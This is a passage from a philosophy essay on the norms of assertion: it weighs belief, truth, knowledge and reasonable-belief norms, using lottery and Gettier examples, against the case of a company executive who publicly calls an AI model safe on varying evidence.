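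This causes problems when non-experts are also listening. Dethier imagines Edward, a climate scientist whose new method suggests that humans have contributed less to global warming than previously thought. Edward knows that, given thirty years of research, the most likely explanation is an error in his method. His colleagues will treat the paper as a reason to examine the method, but he is certain that media outlets that deny climate change will misuse it. He publishes without making the limits of his claim clear. Dethier thinks Edward's assertion is improper because he writes as if only experts will read the paper.

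A public safety declaration is much more like Edward's paper than Zahra's. The executive's audience don't know what evidence she has left out, and they will use the model rather than design the next experiment. Dang and Bright would not defend her either, since they explicitly exclude statements to the public and to policymakers. A technical paper for safety researchers would be closer to the setting they mean, but a company that expects reporters to quote the paper has to write for the reporters' readers too. Dang and Bright observe in Nautilus' *How to Make Sense of Contradictory Science Papers* that many people expect researchers at least to believe what they publish.

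### The five cases

The verdicts depend on whether belief has a rule of its own, and on what that rule requires:

| Version of the belief norm | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief is enough | Proper | Proper | Proper | Proper | Improper |
| Belief is required, and must rest on good grounds | Improper | Improper | Proper | Proper | Improper |
| Belief is required, and must be knowledge | Improper | Improper | Improper | Proper | Improper |

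Case 5 is improper on every version, because the executive doesn't believe what she says. The simple version therefore rules out a true claim backed by thorough testing in case 5, but permits a false claim backed by almost nothing in case 2. This awkward result is tolerable if the norm is only a test of sincerity, but the norm would be a poor guide to whose assurances deserve trust.

Oppy's general rule clears the executive in cases 1 and 2, and so does Mandelkern and Dorst's basic rule if we look only at whether she believes what she says. Neither view clears her so easily once we consider where she is speaking, because Oppy allows stricter rules for authoritative assertions, and Mandelkern and Dorst allow stricter standards in cautious conversations. Bach and Hindriks do not clear her, because she doesn't know that the model is safe. But if Ball's objection to their argument succeeds and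 nobody can repair the argument, they have shown only that she was wrong to believe the model is safe, not that she was wrong to say so.

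## The test of truth

If sincerity is the only test, the executive does nothing improper in case 2, where she calls a dangerous model safe based on some demonstrations. Her claim is improper under the truth norm, for which her beliefs and reasons don't matter. She breaks this norm in cases 2 and 3, where the model is unsafe, and satisfies it in cases 1, 4 and 5, where the model is safe. She doesn't believe her claim in case 5, so anyone who objects to her insincerity there needs a further rule.

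### Asserting what one doesn't know

Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, argues that a truth norm, combined with the general norms of conversation, explains people's assertions better than a knowledge norm does. His best-known example is a prediction by Captain Jack Aubrey, who has long experience of fighting the French navy and has spent the day watching ships manoeuvre. At two in the afternoon he says, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." Nobody has intercepted the French orders, so Aubrey doesn't know this, but it seems a perfectly good thing to say.

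Benton (2012) replies in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions* that even Aubrey's remark is subject to the knowledge norm. It would sound bad if Aubrey added "but I don't know that they will". In Weiner's telling, Pullings asks how he knows, and Aubrey admits that he doesn't and offers the claim as "my prediction". Benton takes this as a retreat to something weaker. He thinks the original remark seems acceptable only because officers in battle have to act on predictions, so nobody holds them to the usual standard.

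Whoever is right about Aubrey, his case offers little support to an executive who has poor grounds for her safety claims. Aubrey has years of experience and a day's observation to rely on, so his case suggests at most that a speaker with good evidence may assert something she doesn't know. He also has to make a decision before dark, whereas a company can usually postpone a launch.

Whiting, in *Stick to the Facts*, defends a stronger version of the norm, on which one may assert *p* if and only if *p* is true. He thinks this follows from the platitude that it is correct to assert something just when it is so. He also finds it easy to see why people would have such a rule, since falsehoods mislead, and people with false beliefs have trouble getting what they want. It is harder to see why a rule would forbid asserting truths that the speaker does not know.

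The difficulty for both philosophers is that some true assertions seem improper. Suppose the organisers of a lottery have drawn the winner from a million tickets but haven't announced it, and Elliot tells Stanley flatly, "Your ticket didn't win." Elliot is almost certainly right, yet it seems improper for him to say so. Weiner argues that because Stanley already knows the odds, the remark would be worth making only if Elliot had inside information, so it misleadingly suggests that he has. Whiting, following Williamson, objects that speakers can normally cancel a suggestion of this kind by disowning it, but Elliot's remark would still seem improper if he added that he had no inside information.

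Whiting's own explanation relies on the difference between there being a warrant for an act, meaning something that permits it, and a person having that warrant. Snow may warrant Harry's staying indoors whether or not he knows about it, but he can stay indoors for that reason only if he knows it is snowing. Whiting assumes, as several defenders of the knowledge norm do, that people can act on a fact only if they know it. If Stanley's ticket lost, there is a warrant for what Elliot says, but Elliot doesn't have it. "How do you know?" is then a way of asking whether a speaker has the warrant for her assertion.

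Whiting uses the same distinction to argue against the knowledge norm. If knowledge were the warrant for an assertion, a speaker would have that warrant only if she knew that she knew. But it would be absurdly demanding to ask someone who says the bank is closed, "Do you know that you know the bank is closed?"

In case 1, a warrant exists for the executive's statement, because the model is safe, but she doesn't have it. Whiting denies that a person needs to have the warrant in order to act permissibly, so it doesn't follow that she should have kept quiet. He sees that requiring people to have it would bring back the knowledge norm, because having this warrant takes knowledge, and people could then assert only what they know. He can therefore explain why her assertion seems defective, but he has not shown that she broke any rule by making it.

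### From truth to evidence

A defender of the truth norm can try to get a duty to have evidence out of the duty to say only what is true. Williamson, who rejects the truth norm, set out the reasoning on its behalf. People should not bury the living, so they should not bury anyone without evidence that the person is dead. Someone who buries a body without checking is irresponsible even if the person turns out to have been dead. Applied to the executive, the argument runs:

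1. One must assert that the model is safe only if it is safe.
2. If one must do something only when a condition holds, one must do it only if one has evidence that the condition holds.
3. So one must assert that the model is safe only if one has evidence that it is.

This would put the executive at fault in case 1 as well as case 2, if she has less evidence than required. But the second step doesn't settle how much evidence is required. Her demonstrations are some evidence, just as an undertaker who glances at a motionless body from the doorway has some evidence of death. The burial example is persuasive because we assume a high standard of evidence, and we assume it because the mistake would be horrible. A false assurance about a catastrophe would be horrible too, so the executive also needs strong evidence. However, the standard is strict because of how much harm an error could do, not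 because of the truth norm.

Williamson's objection is different: Elliot shouldn't say flatly that the ticket lost, even though his evidence gives a 999,999 in a million chance that it did. Williamson concludes that a derived duty to have evidence does not fully explain what is wrong with assertions like Elliot's. The objection matters less for an executive who is willing to state the odds, since Elliot could properly have said that the ticket almost certainly lost.

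### Unlucky and lucky assertions

The truth norm's verdict on case 3 seems harsh. Marsili gives an everyday parallel in *Truth and assertion*. Francesca keeps an inherited rock collection in a very secure safe. When a friend asks whether she owns any meteorites, she says she has a tiny one at home, not knowing that thieves emptied the safe that afternoon. Her answer is false, but it would be strange to reproach her for it. The executive in case 3 is in much the same position, except that far more depends on her being right.

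Yet people criticise false statements for being false, not only because the speaker was careless. Marsili's puzzle is how to explain both this criticism and why nobody reproaches Francesca. A norm that requires truth explains the criticism but seems to imply that Francesca deserves it too. If the norm requires only reasonable belief, she did nothing wrong, but there is also nothing wrong with the falsehood itself.

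In case 1, the truth norm is instead too lenient. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a true statement can still be improper, since the speaker may have relied on flimsy evidence or wishful thinking. The objection applies most directly to Whiting, who holds that truth is enough. A defender of the norm who claims only that truth is necessary need not approve of the executive's statement, but will need another rule to fault it.

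The executive violates the truth norm in case 2 but not in case 1, although she did equally little in both to find out whether the model was safe. Listeners at the press conference also cannot apply the norm, because nobody in the room knows the facts. Whiting would answer that a norm sets the standard an act must meet and need not tell anyone how to recognise whether the act meets it. That is a fair answer, but the public then needs another test to decide whether to rely on the statement before the facts come out.

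### Propriety of two kinds

The standard defence of norms that require truth is to judge each assertion twice. DeRose calls an assertion primarily proper if it actually meets the norm, and secondarily proper if the speaker reasonably thinks that it does. With truth as the norm, the five cases come out as follows:

| Case | Primary propriety | Secondary propriety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proper | Improper |
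| 2 | Improper | Improper |
| 3 | Improper | Proper |
| 4 | Proper | Proper |
| 5 | Proper | Improper if she must hold the belief, otherwise proper |

Williamson makes a similar point in terms of excuses. He imagines someone looking out on a winter's day at what seems to be snow but is really foam left by a film crew. If that person says there is snow outside, they break the norm, but their mistake is reasonable, and that excuses it. On this account, the executive in case 3 has an excuse. In case 1 she doesn't need an excuse for saying something false, because her claim was true, though she had no good reason to think so.

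A person can break a rule without deserving blame. In an example from Turri's *Objections and Replies*, a baking contest allows no sweetener except natural sugar, and Brenda unwittingly uses an artificial one because of a mix-up at the factory. She has broken the rules, but nobody should criticise her. Turri thinks philosophers who see no breach in assertions that are false through bad luck are making a common mistake, and he has run experiments to show that people often deny that a blameless person broke a rule.

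Lackey doubts that "secondary propriety" is a kind of propriety. Her example is Toby, a football player who has lost a contact lens and throws an illegal pass that he reasonably believes is legal. She says that he has an excuse, but that the pass was in no sense proper. Weiner answers that it would still be wrong to criticise Toby, and that this is all secondary propriety means. If so, the dispute over Toby is largely about a term that Williamson can do without. Lackey disagrees more deeply with both Weiner and Williamson because she thinks an unlucky assertion needs no excuse.

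In a draft of his paper on the norms of assertion, Kvanvig raises a practical worry. Someone who asks what to do wants one answer, and it doesn't help to hear that one course would be justified and the other excusable. A defender can reply that the speaker should ask herself whether the claim is true and answer as well as her evidence allows. But the executive has the same evidence in cases 3 and 4, so she must get the same advice in both. That advice can depend only on her evidence, so only the secondary standard can guide her when she speaks.

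Mikkel Gerken objects that the appeal to excuses is ad hoc. Critics quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also find it too general. Like van Elswyk and Benton's comparison with queues, it could explain away counterexamples to almost any norm. A defender therefore needs an independent account of when a speaker has an excuse. Williamson proposes, roughly, that she has one if she did what someone disposed to follow the norm would have done in her situation. This gives the defence some content, but it doesn't show that the norm is truth rather than something more or less demanding.

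Peter Pagin questions the evidence that false assertions are improper, because the judgments that seem to support a truth requirement may really "track moral considerations". After a model has killed people, the words "our model is safe" sound dreadful, but we may be reacting to the deaths rather than to the falsehood. Turri answers with experiments that measured moral judgments separately. Without such evidence, a strong reaction to a disaster gives little reason to believe in a primary impropriety.

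Marsili adds that the defence changes the intuition it was meant to respect. People feel that Francesca did nothing impermissible, not that she did something impermissible and has a good excuse.

### No excuse in case 2

Even if all these objections fail, the defence doesn't help the executive in case 2, because it protects only speakers who reasonably believed that they were meeting the norm. Her belief was sincere, but she based it on a good opinion of her engineers and on demonstrations that weren't designed to find dangerous behaviour. She also fails Williamson's test for an excuse, because someone disposed to call a model safe only when it is safe would have asked for test results first or made a weaker claim.

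The defence has to depend on whether it was reasonable for her to rely on the demonstrations, even if they seemed like strong evidence to her. If her own opinion of her evidence were enough, the defence would excuse every confident speaker, and secondary propriety would be no different from sincerity. A sensible person with the same information could have told her that it wasn't reasonable to rely on them.

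In case 1 her statement is true, so she has no falsehood to excuse, but she had no more right to expect it to be true than she had in case 2. The secondary standard, reasonableness, thus separates cases 1 and 2 from cases 3 and 4, while the truth norm separates cases 1 and 4 from cases 2 and 3. Anyone who thinks that what is wrong in case 2 is equally wrong in case 1 is relying on the standard of reasonableness, whether or not that standard derives from the truth norm.

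### Truth as an aim

Marsili proposes a way to keep the connection between assertion and truth without condemning Francesca. Games have aims as well as rules. A footballer who takes a penalty aims to score, but the rules allow her to take the kick even if she will miss. An aim determines whether an act succeeds, while a rule determines whether it is permissible. Marsili holds that truth is the aim of assertion, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes to Bernard Williams and Michael Dummett. A false assertion fails, and people can criticise it for failing, as fans criticise a missed penalty, even though the speaker may have broken no rule.

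This aim belongs to the practice of assertion and may differ from the speaker's own. A chess player may want only to bore his opponent, but checkmate is still the aim of chess. Likewise, an executive who says a model is safe only to raise the share price fails as an asserter if the model is unsafe, even if the price goes up.

Marsili suggests telling aims from rules by asking whether a competent and careful person can typically try to meet the condition and fail. Players often try to score and miss, but chess players seldom try to move a bishop diagonally and fail. Since careful speakers often try to say something true and fail, truth looks like an aim. Turri objected that people's reactions to unlucky assertions are consistent with one another, so there is no puzzle to solve. Marsili agrees that they are consistent, but replies that a theory still has to explain them all and that Turri did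 not address this test.

The test is less decisive than it looks. Basketball teams must move the ball out of their own half within eight seconds, and they sometimes try and fail. Marsili responds that a player who put the rules first could always avoid the violation, if necessary by giving up the ball. But a speaker who put truth first could usually avoid falsehood too, by hedging or saying nothing. The executive in case 3 could have said, "Our tests found no serious problem." If being able to avoid a violation shows that the eight-second limit is a rule, being able to avoid falsehood is some reason to think that truth could be one too.

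Even if Marsili is right, an aim doesn't settle what speakers may do, so his proposal also needs a rule that doesn't require truth. If that rule were the belief norm, the executive's assertion in case 2 would be unsuccessful but permissible. Marsili suggests the reasonable-belief norm instead, because a rational attempt to say something true involves saying only what it is reasonable to believe. *Affermazioni e verità fra regole e scopi* (Marsili 2022) later derives looser limits, which vary with the context, from the aim of truth and general principles of cooperation. Under the reasonable-belief norm, the executive in case 1 is like a player who shuts her eyes, kicks, and scores. Her assertion succeeds, but she had no right to make it.

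### When the model proves unsafe

Suppose outside researchers find a flaw six months after the launch that makes the model far more dangerous than the company thought. According to the truth norm, the executive broke a rule when she spoke in both cases, though she had an excuse only in case 3. On Marsili's view, her assertion failed in both cases, and if he is right to add the reasonable-belief norm, it was impermissible only in case 2.

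Both verdicts concern what the executive said at the press conference. The philosopher John MacFarlane, who accepts a truth rule for assertion, adds that a speaker must retract, or take back, an earlier assertion if it is untrue. He developed this second rule for claims whose truth may depend on who is judging them, such as claims about taste, but it also applies to plain matters of fact. The executive can't undo having called the model safe, but she can stop standing behind the claim, and then nobody has reason to go on relying on her word for it.

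The duty to retract is the same in cases 2 and 3. Good grounds may excuse her for saying that the model was safe, but they don't entitle her to leave the statement uncorrected once she learns of the flaw. A speaker may have to take back something that it was reasonable to say, just as a manufacturer may have to recall a car that it was right to sell on the evidence it had at the time. It therefore doesn't follow from the duty to retract that the original assertion was improper, though some philosophers take the duty as evidence that it was. A retraction also doesn't cancel her responsibility for harm that people suffered while they relied on her.

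Whether she must retract depends on what she claimed. If "safe" meant that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 10,000, a catastrophe wouldn't strictly prove her wrong, because unlikely things happen. It would still be powerful evidence. Suppose the company's tests had made it 95% likely that the chance was 1 in 20,000, and 5% likely that it was 1 in 100. After a catastrophe, the probability that she was wrong rises from 5% to

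(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.00005) ≈ 91%.

She should not wait for proof. But if she spoke only about the model with its safeguards in place, and thieves later ran a stolen copy without them, her statement may still be true. She would owe the public a warning about the stolen copy, but not a retraction.

In case 1 there is no such flaw, so MacFarlane's rule never requires her to take anything back. If she later realises how little evidence she had, she can still tell the public that she spoke before anyone had done the tests.

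## The test of knowledge

In case 1 the executive satisfies the truth norm by luck, but she violates the knowledge norm, which permits her to assert only what she knows.

The idea behind this norm is older than the present debate. In the 1940s the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore observed that it sounds absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do". Benton notes in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* that A. M. MacIver had discussed such sentences in 1938. Moore thought that people who assert something imply that they know it. Max Black argued similarly in 1952, and in 1975 Peter Unger added evidence from the way people challenge one another's statements. All three were describing how speakers present themselves. Williamson turned this description into a rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule would explain why speakers present themselves as knowing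 what they assert, because someone who takes part in a practice whose rule everybody grasps presents herself as following it.

The case for the norm rests mainly on three patterns in how people talk. Its defenders argue that the norm explains each pattern best, so the strength of their argument depends on how much better it does this than rival explanations.

### "It's safe, but I don't know that it is"

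Suppose the executive says, "Our model is safe, but I don't know that it is." In case 1 this sentence is exactly true. It also makes perfect sense after an "if", as in "If the model is safe but I don't know that it is, we should keep testing". Yet it would be bizarre to assert it. The knowledge norm explains why:

1. She may assert the whole sentence only if she knows that the whole sentence is true.
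2. To know that, she must know both halves. She must know that the model is safe, and she must also know that she doesn't know this.
3. Nobody can know something false. So if she knows that she doesn't know the model is safe, then she really doesn't know it.
4. She would therefore have to know and not know the same thing, which is impossible.

Nobody can meet the norm with a sentence of this form, even when it is true. The truth norm doesn't directly rule such sentences out, because it permits any true sentence. Benton finds the same clash in other sentences, such as "I don't know whether it's safe, but I can tell you that it is". The speaker seems to use "can" to claim a permission that they gave up in the first half of the sentence.

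Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, think a rule that requires only justified belief explains Moore's sentence equally well. Suppose Max is fully justified in believing that it is raining. To be justified in adding that he doesn't know it, he would need good reason to think that some ingredient of knowledge is missing. But good reason to think that it isn't raining, that his evidence is poor, or that he is right only by accident would destroy his justification for believing that it is raining. He might instead think that he doesn't believe it, but people are seldom wrong about what they believe. So he can hardly be justified in asserting both halves of the sentence.

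This works well for rain but less well for lottery tickets. Someone who holds one ticket in 20 million has excellent reason to believe that it lost. Many philosophers think she also has good reason to deny that she knows this. If they are right, a rule of justified belief should let her say "It lost, but I don't know that it did", which still sounds wrong. Hill and Schechter can reply that she may well know that it lost.

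A second rival explanation needs no special rule for assertion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, speakers may simply represent themselves as knowing what they assert, and the only rule involved may be the general one against misleading people. The executive's sentence then sounds absurd because she presents herself as knowing something and immediately denies knowing it. This is a good reason to doubt that Moore's sentences prove that a norm of assertion exists. But it doesn't help the executive much, because when she says flatly that the model is safe, she still implies to the public that she knows it, and in cases 1 and 2 she doesn't.

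### "How do you know?"

In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, Turri recalls that someone once stopped him mid-conversation by asking how he knew. The question is a reasonable response to almost any assertion, even if the speaker said nothing about knowing, and "I never claimed to know it" would be a poor answer. A listener can also press harder by asking "Do you know that?", or reject the claim outright with "You don't know that!" The knowledge norm explains why these remarks are increasingly aggressive. "How do you know?" implicitly questions the speaker's authority to make the assertion, "Do you know that?" questions it openly, and "You don't know that!" denies it.

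People also prompt assertions by asking about knowledge. "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" are usually interchangeable. Benton connects the challenge to Moore's sentence. If a man says it is raining, admits when asked that he doesn't know this, and then insists, "Still, it's raining," he has asserted both parts of Moore's absurd sentence, one at a time. The knowledge norm explains both patterns in the same way, which Benton thinks counts in its favour.

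The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, calls the challenge argument the least compelling of the three, partly because a speaker can usually meet the challenge by giving good reasons for what she said, without proving that they amount to knowledge. People also respond to assertions with "Is that true?" and "You don't believe that!", which by the same reasoning would support the truth norm and the belief norm. Turri has a good reply to this second point, which is that knowledge requires truth and belief, so anyone who questions whether a claim is true, or whether the speaker believes it, is also questioning whether she knows it.

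The challenge does show that a speaker owes her listeners some account of her grounds. If a reporter asks the executive how she knows that the model is safe, "I sincerely believe it" doesn't answer the question. This counts against the view that sincere belief is enough, but it doesn't settle whether she needs knowledge or only good reasons.

### Certainty as a stricter standard

Turri's reply doesn't cover the challenge "Are you sure?", which seems to require more than knowledge to answer. Stanley (2008) argues in *Knowledge and Certainty* that the same patterns support a stricter rule, the certainty norm, under which you should assert only what you are certain of. "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds about as odd as Moore's original sentence, and "Are you sure?" is as natural a challenge as "How do you know?"

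Stanley distinguishes subjective from epistemic certainty. People are subjectively certain when they are as confident as they can be. They are epistemically certain when they know something, or are in a position to know it, on evidence that justifies it to the highest degree. Subjective certainty alone would be a poor test for safety claims because it would favour executives who never doubt themselves, whereas epistemic certainty would require excellent evidence.

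Stanley argues that knowledge doesn't always involve certainty. If it did, the knowledge norm would explain his examples too. In an example he takes from Unger, a student hesitantly answers that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066, and the examiner accepts that the student knows the date, although the student clearly isn't certain of it. The philosopher Jacques-Henri Vollet also defends a certainty norm, but holds that the degree of certainty a speaker needs varies with context.

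The way people ask questions is some evidence that assertion requires knowledge rather than certainty. "Do you know whether the model is safe?" is a normal way to open the subject, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes of such questions, "Are you certain that it's safe?" is not. It sounds like a follow-up to an answer the speaker has already given. This suggests that listeners ask for certainty when an ordinary assertion isn't enough for them, as a reporter asking about a possible catastrophe may have every reason to do.

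### Lottery tickets

The third pattern concerns statements that are almost sure to be true. Elliot's "Your ticket didn't win" seemed improper although it had a 999,999 in a million chance of being true, and an even higher chance doesn't seem to make such a statement proper. In *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996), DeRose considers a lottery with 20 million tickets and one winner. "It's probably a loser" seems fine, and so does "It's quite certain that it's a loser", but "It's a loser" does not. Defenders of the knowledge norm explain this by saying that the speaker doesn't know the ticket lost. The example is awkward for Stanley, because it suggests that people will call something certain when they aren't entitled to assert it flatly.

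John Hawthorne holds that even a person with such good odds lacks knowledge, and Hill and Schechter set out his argument. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and ticket 1,000 will win. If you know from the odds alone that ticket 1 will lose, you can know the same about tickets 2 to 999, because your evidence about each is the same. You could then combine these pieces of knowledge to learn that the first 999 tickets will all lose, and therefore that ticket 1,000 will win. It is absurd that you could learn the winner this way, so you didn't know that ticket 1 would lose.

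Hill and Schechter reject the step of combining the beliefs into one, because small risks of error add up. Each of the 999 beliefs is 99.9% likely to be true, but the chance that all of them are true is only 0.1%. They conclude that you can know each of several things without being able to know that all of them are true.

Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, keeps the step but thinks knowledge depends on whether you could easily have been wrong, rather than on high probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes this requirement, called "safety" in a sense unrelated to product safety. A lottery player who believes their ticket lost could easily have been wrong, since a slightly different draw would have made it win. This might help with a puzzle that Zhao (2023) describes in *How to play the lottery safely*: people often seem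 to know things even when they are more likely to be mistaken than a lottery player is. For example, you can apparently learn that your ticket lost by reading the results in a newspaper, though newspapers sometimes print the wrong number.

But it isn't always improper to say flatly that a ticket will lose. In Hill and Schechter's example, Dan is working out whether he can afford a sailboat and wants to allow for a possible lottery win. His friend Jerry tells him to get serious and says they both know he isn't going to win. Jerry's remark seems perfectly sensible. Turri supports the knowledge norm but leaves lotteries out of his case for it in *The Express Knowledge Account*, because he sees nothing wrong with telling people that they will lose. Benton also gives the lottery evidence less weight than the rest.

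Hill and Schechter think a flat statement is out of place when the listener's decision depends on the small remaining chance. Suppose Mary is deciding whether to sell her lottery ticket for a penny. With ten million tickets and a $20 million prize, hers is worth about $2 on average. "It's going to lose" is almost certainly true, but it would encourage her to make a bad bargain, so she needs to hear the odds. This explanation fits both Dan and Mary without requiring speakers to know what they assert, so the lottery argument gives the knowledge norm only modest support.

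Jonathan Adler, whose argument Benton reports, offers different evidence that people don't treat assertions as mere reports of high probability. A detective says that Miss Scarlett did it or the weapon was a wrench. A colleague replies that the wrench is too heavy for Miss Scarlett. If each half of the detective's claim were independently 90% likely, the whole claim would start out 99% likely, and the reply would lower that to about 95%. But nobody takes the reply as a reason to doubt the detective. People combine the two remarks and conclude that exactly one half of the detective's claim is true. Adler thinks this is because each speaker assumes the other knows their remark is true. The example may only show that people reason from whatever they have accepted for the purposes of the conversation, as Kim and Mira did with their assumption.

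### One chance in 100,000

Suppose the chance that the model will cause a disaster in the coming year, given all the executive's evidence, is 1 in 100,000. May she say "It will not cause a disaster", or only state the odds?

The case for stating only the odds follows directly from the lottery. A disaster is 200 times as likely as a win for DeRose's ticket holder, who isn't entitled to say that the ticket lost. Hawthorne's argument applies too. Imagine 100,000 products, each with the same independent risk. If every manufacturer knew that its own product would cause no disaster, someone who gathered all their statements could come to know that there would be no disaster at all. Yet the chance of at least one is

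1 − 0.99999^100,000 ≈ 63%.

However, people make unqualified statements every day that are much more likely than 1 in 100,000 to prove false, such as "I'll be in the office tomorrow." Hawthorne says he can't ordinarily claim to know even that his car is still where he parked it. If a tiny risk is enough to make the executive give up her statement, people would probably have to give up many ordinary statements about the future too. On Hill and Schechter's view, she could know that there will be no disaster. They attribute the problem with the 100,000 products to the way risks add up.

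Williamson's approach suggests that whether the executive knows depends on where the remaining risk comes from. If the model refuses almost all dangerous requests but occasionally lets one through at random, a disaster is like a winning lottery ticket, and she doesn't know that it won't happen. But the company may understand why the model can't give dangerous help, for instance because it never learned the necessary chemistry. The 1 in 100,000 then only allows for an unsuspected mistake in that reasoning. If there is no such mistake, and there couldn't easily have been one, she may well know. Turri, in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, draws a related distinction between a general rate, such as the share of all tickets that lose, and information about a particular item.

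So perhaps she can know that there will be no disaster, at least in the chemistry case. She should still tell the public the odds, for the reason that applied to Mary. If a disaster would kill a million people, a chance of 1 in 100,000 means ten deaths on average. A government deciding whether to require another safeguard needs that figure, and a flat denial leaves it out.

Stating the odds can also be improper, because the executive has to estimate them, whereas a lottery player can calculate them by counting tickets. Suppose her evidence makes it 90% likely that the model carries no risk and 10% likely that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000. Her overall estimate is then 1 in 100,000 a year. But if "safe" means that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000, there is a 10% probability that the model isn't safe, so she doesn't know that it is. "Our best estimate is 1 in 100,000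 a year" would be a fair description of her evidence, particularly if she explained how uncertain the estimate is.

### Right by accident

A familiar objection to the knowledge norm comes from Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by accident. They are named after Edmund Gettier, who discussed such examples in 1963. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you look at a café clock that shows 4:35. The clock stopped days ago, but the time happens to be 4:35. If someone asks you the time, "4:35" seems a proper answer, even though you don't know that it is right.

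A sixth case could have this structure, though none of the five does. Suppose the executive's company tests a model thoroughly, but through a mix-up that nobody could have spotted, the results in her report belong to a different model. The model she releases happens to be just as safe. She believes that it is safe, she has good reason to, and she is right. But she doesn't know it, because her evidence is about the other model. The knowledge norm implies that she shouldn't have said it was safe, which seems harsh.

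Defenders of the norm usually reply that she has an excuse, as does someone who asserts something false on good grounds. Hill and Schechter answer that this makes the practice of assertion needlessly complicated. If people routinely forgive speakers who have good reasons but lack knowledge, it would be simpler to suppose that the rule requires only good reasons.

Turri complains that philosophers group together examples that have little in common. In one, a driver sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes and says it is a barn. Philosophers often deny that she knows this, but Turri thinks it is natural to say that she does. He may be right, since she sees the barn itself. The executive's case is different, because the mixed-up test results have no connection with the safety of the model she released.

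If the executive learned of the mix-up, she would have to withdraw her assurance and have the model tested, although nothing she said was false. Having to withdraw it doesn't show that the original assertion was improper, just as having to retract a false claim doesn't. The reasonable-belief norm would also forbid her to repeat the assurance once she no longer had good reason to believe it. The objection therefore remains a real problem for the knowledge norm, though a smaller one for people who already accept the defence from excuses.

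### What the norm permits

The executive satisfies the knowledge norm in only one of the five cases, case 4. The norm therefore treats cases 1 and 2 alike, which the truth norm cannot do. The drawback is that the executive also violates the norm in case 3, which only an excuse distinguishes from the first two.

Benton says that a speaker who wants to follow the norm should keep quiet whenever she judges that she doesn't know. This is good advice for someone with a realistic view of her evidence. It helps the executive in cases 1 and 2 less because, as Benton notes, believing something outright can feel just like knowing it. She would do better to imagine an informed critic asking how she knows, and see whether she has any answer except that the demonstrations went well.

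The norm would rule out many unqualified claims of safety. Few companies could know that a powerful model will never contribute to a catastrophe, because they would have to foresee how millions of people will use it. As the example of the 1,000 refusals showed, it is much easier to know that a model passed its tests than that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. A company can also know that some very limited systems are safe in a broader sense. For example, an offline program that only sorts photographs won't help anyone make a biological weapon.

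Opponents often object that the knowledge norm is too strict, and some of their examples are persuasive. In seminars, philosophers flatly assert theories that equally capable colleagues reject, and probably few of them know their theories are true. If a rule forbids much of what people say without being criticized, we have reason to doubt that they follow it.

Safety claims are a poor example of this problem. An engineer can know that a bridge is safe for 40-tonne trucks because she knows its materials, its design and how similar bridges have held up, so the norm lets her say it is safe. A drug company can't know that a new compound is safe before any patient has taken it, and hardly anyone would call a rule too strict for stopping the company from saying that it is. If most AI companies are closer to the drug company than to the engineer, the norm forbids their claims because their evidence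 is too weak. The norm would be too strict if knowledge required proof that nothing could go wrong, since then even the engineer couldn't call her bridge safe.

The companies could still publish their test results, estimate the risk and explain how they arrived at the estimate. A careful company might lose customers to a competitor that simply announces its model is safe. That is a reason for reporters to ask the competitor how it knows, but it isn't evidence that the competitor was entitled to make the announcement.

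## The test of reasonable belief

A company may have good reason to think its model is safe without knowing that it is. Under the reasonable-belief norm, that is enough for its executive to say the model is safe. In case 3, she does nothing improper and needs no excuse, even though the model turns out to be unsafe. The norm has several versions, which differ on speakers who have excellent evidence for a claim but don't believe the claim or don't use the evidence.

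### Five versions

The philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how people cooperate in conversation, stated the earliest of the versions below. *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* gives the exact wording of most of them.

- Grice's maxim of evidence: "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."
- Igor Douven's rational credibility rule: assert only what it is rational for you to believe.
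- Jennifer Lackey's reasonable-to-believe norm: assert *p* only if it is reasonable for you to believe *p*, and you would be asserting it at least partly for that reason.
- Jonathan Kvanvig's justified-belief norm: assert *p* only if you justifiably believe *p*. The justification must be good enough for knowledge, provided that the belief is also true and not true by accident.
- Mikkel Gerken's norm: assert *p* only if your assertion rests on enough support for believing *p*, given the conversation you are in. In some settings, including much scientific testimony, you must also be able to put your reasons into words.

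None of these requires the assertion to be true, and only Kvanvig's clearly requires the speaker to believe it. Grice has a separate maxim against saying what you believe to be false. But Benton points out in *Gricean Quality* that if both maxims are read literally, a speaker can obey them without having made up her mind whether her claim is true.

Benton thinks Grice had a knowledge standard in mind. In Grice's example, someone asks where C lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the south of France". Grice says the speaker is vague because he lacks adequate evidence for a more precise answer, and so implies that he doesn't know which town C lives in. Benton takes this to suggest that adequate evidence means enough evidence for knowledge. But he admits that weaker standards also fit the example, since someone with no good evidence about the town doesn't know it either. Grice could also have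 written "know" if he had meant it.

Gerken's requirement that speakers be able to state their reasons matters when a speaker is reliable but can't say why. Suppose an engineer's instinct for dangerous models has never been wrong, but nobody has checked its record. Some philosophers would say her reliability justifies her beliefs. In a setting where Gerken requires reasons, the engineer still couldn't properly announce that a model is safe, because she couldn't give a listener any reason to think so. A safety announcement seems to be such a setting, since outsiders can examine only the speaker's reasons.

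### Deriving the norm from rationality

Douven argues that his rule follows from something everyone accepts anyway. Simion, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Do something only if it is rational for you to do it.
2. So assert *p* only if it is rational for you to assert *p*.
3. Believing something is asserting it to yourself, so if it is rational for you to assert *p*, it is rational for you to believe *p*.
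4. So assert *p* only if it is rational for you to believe *p*.

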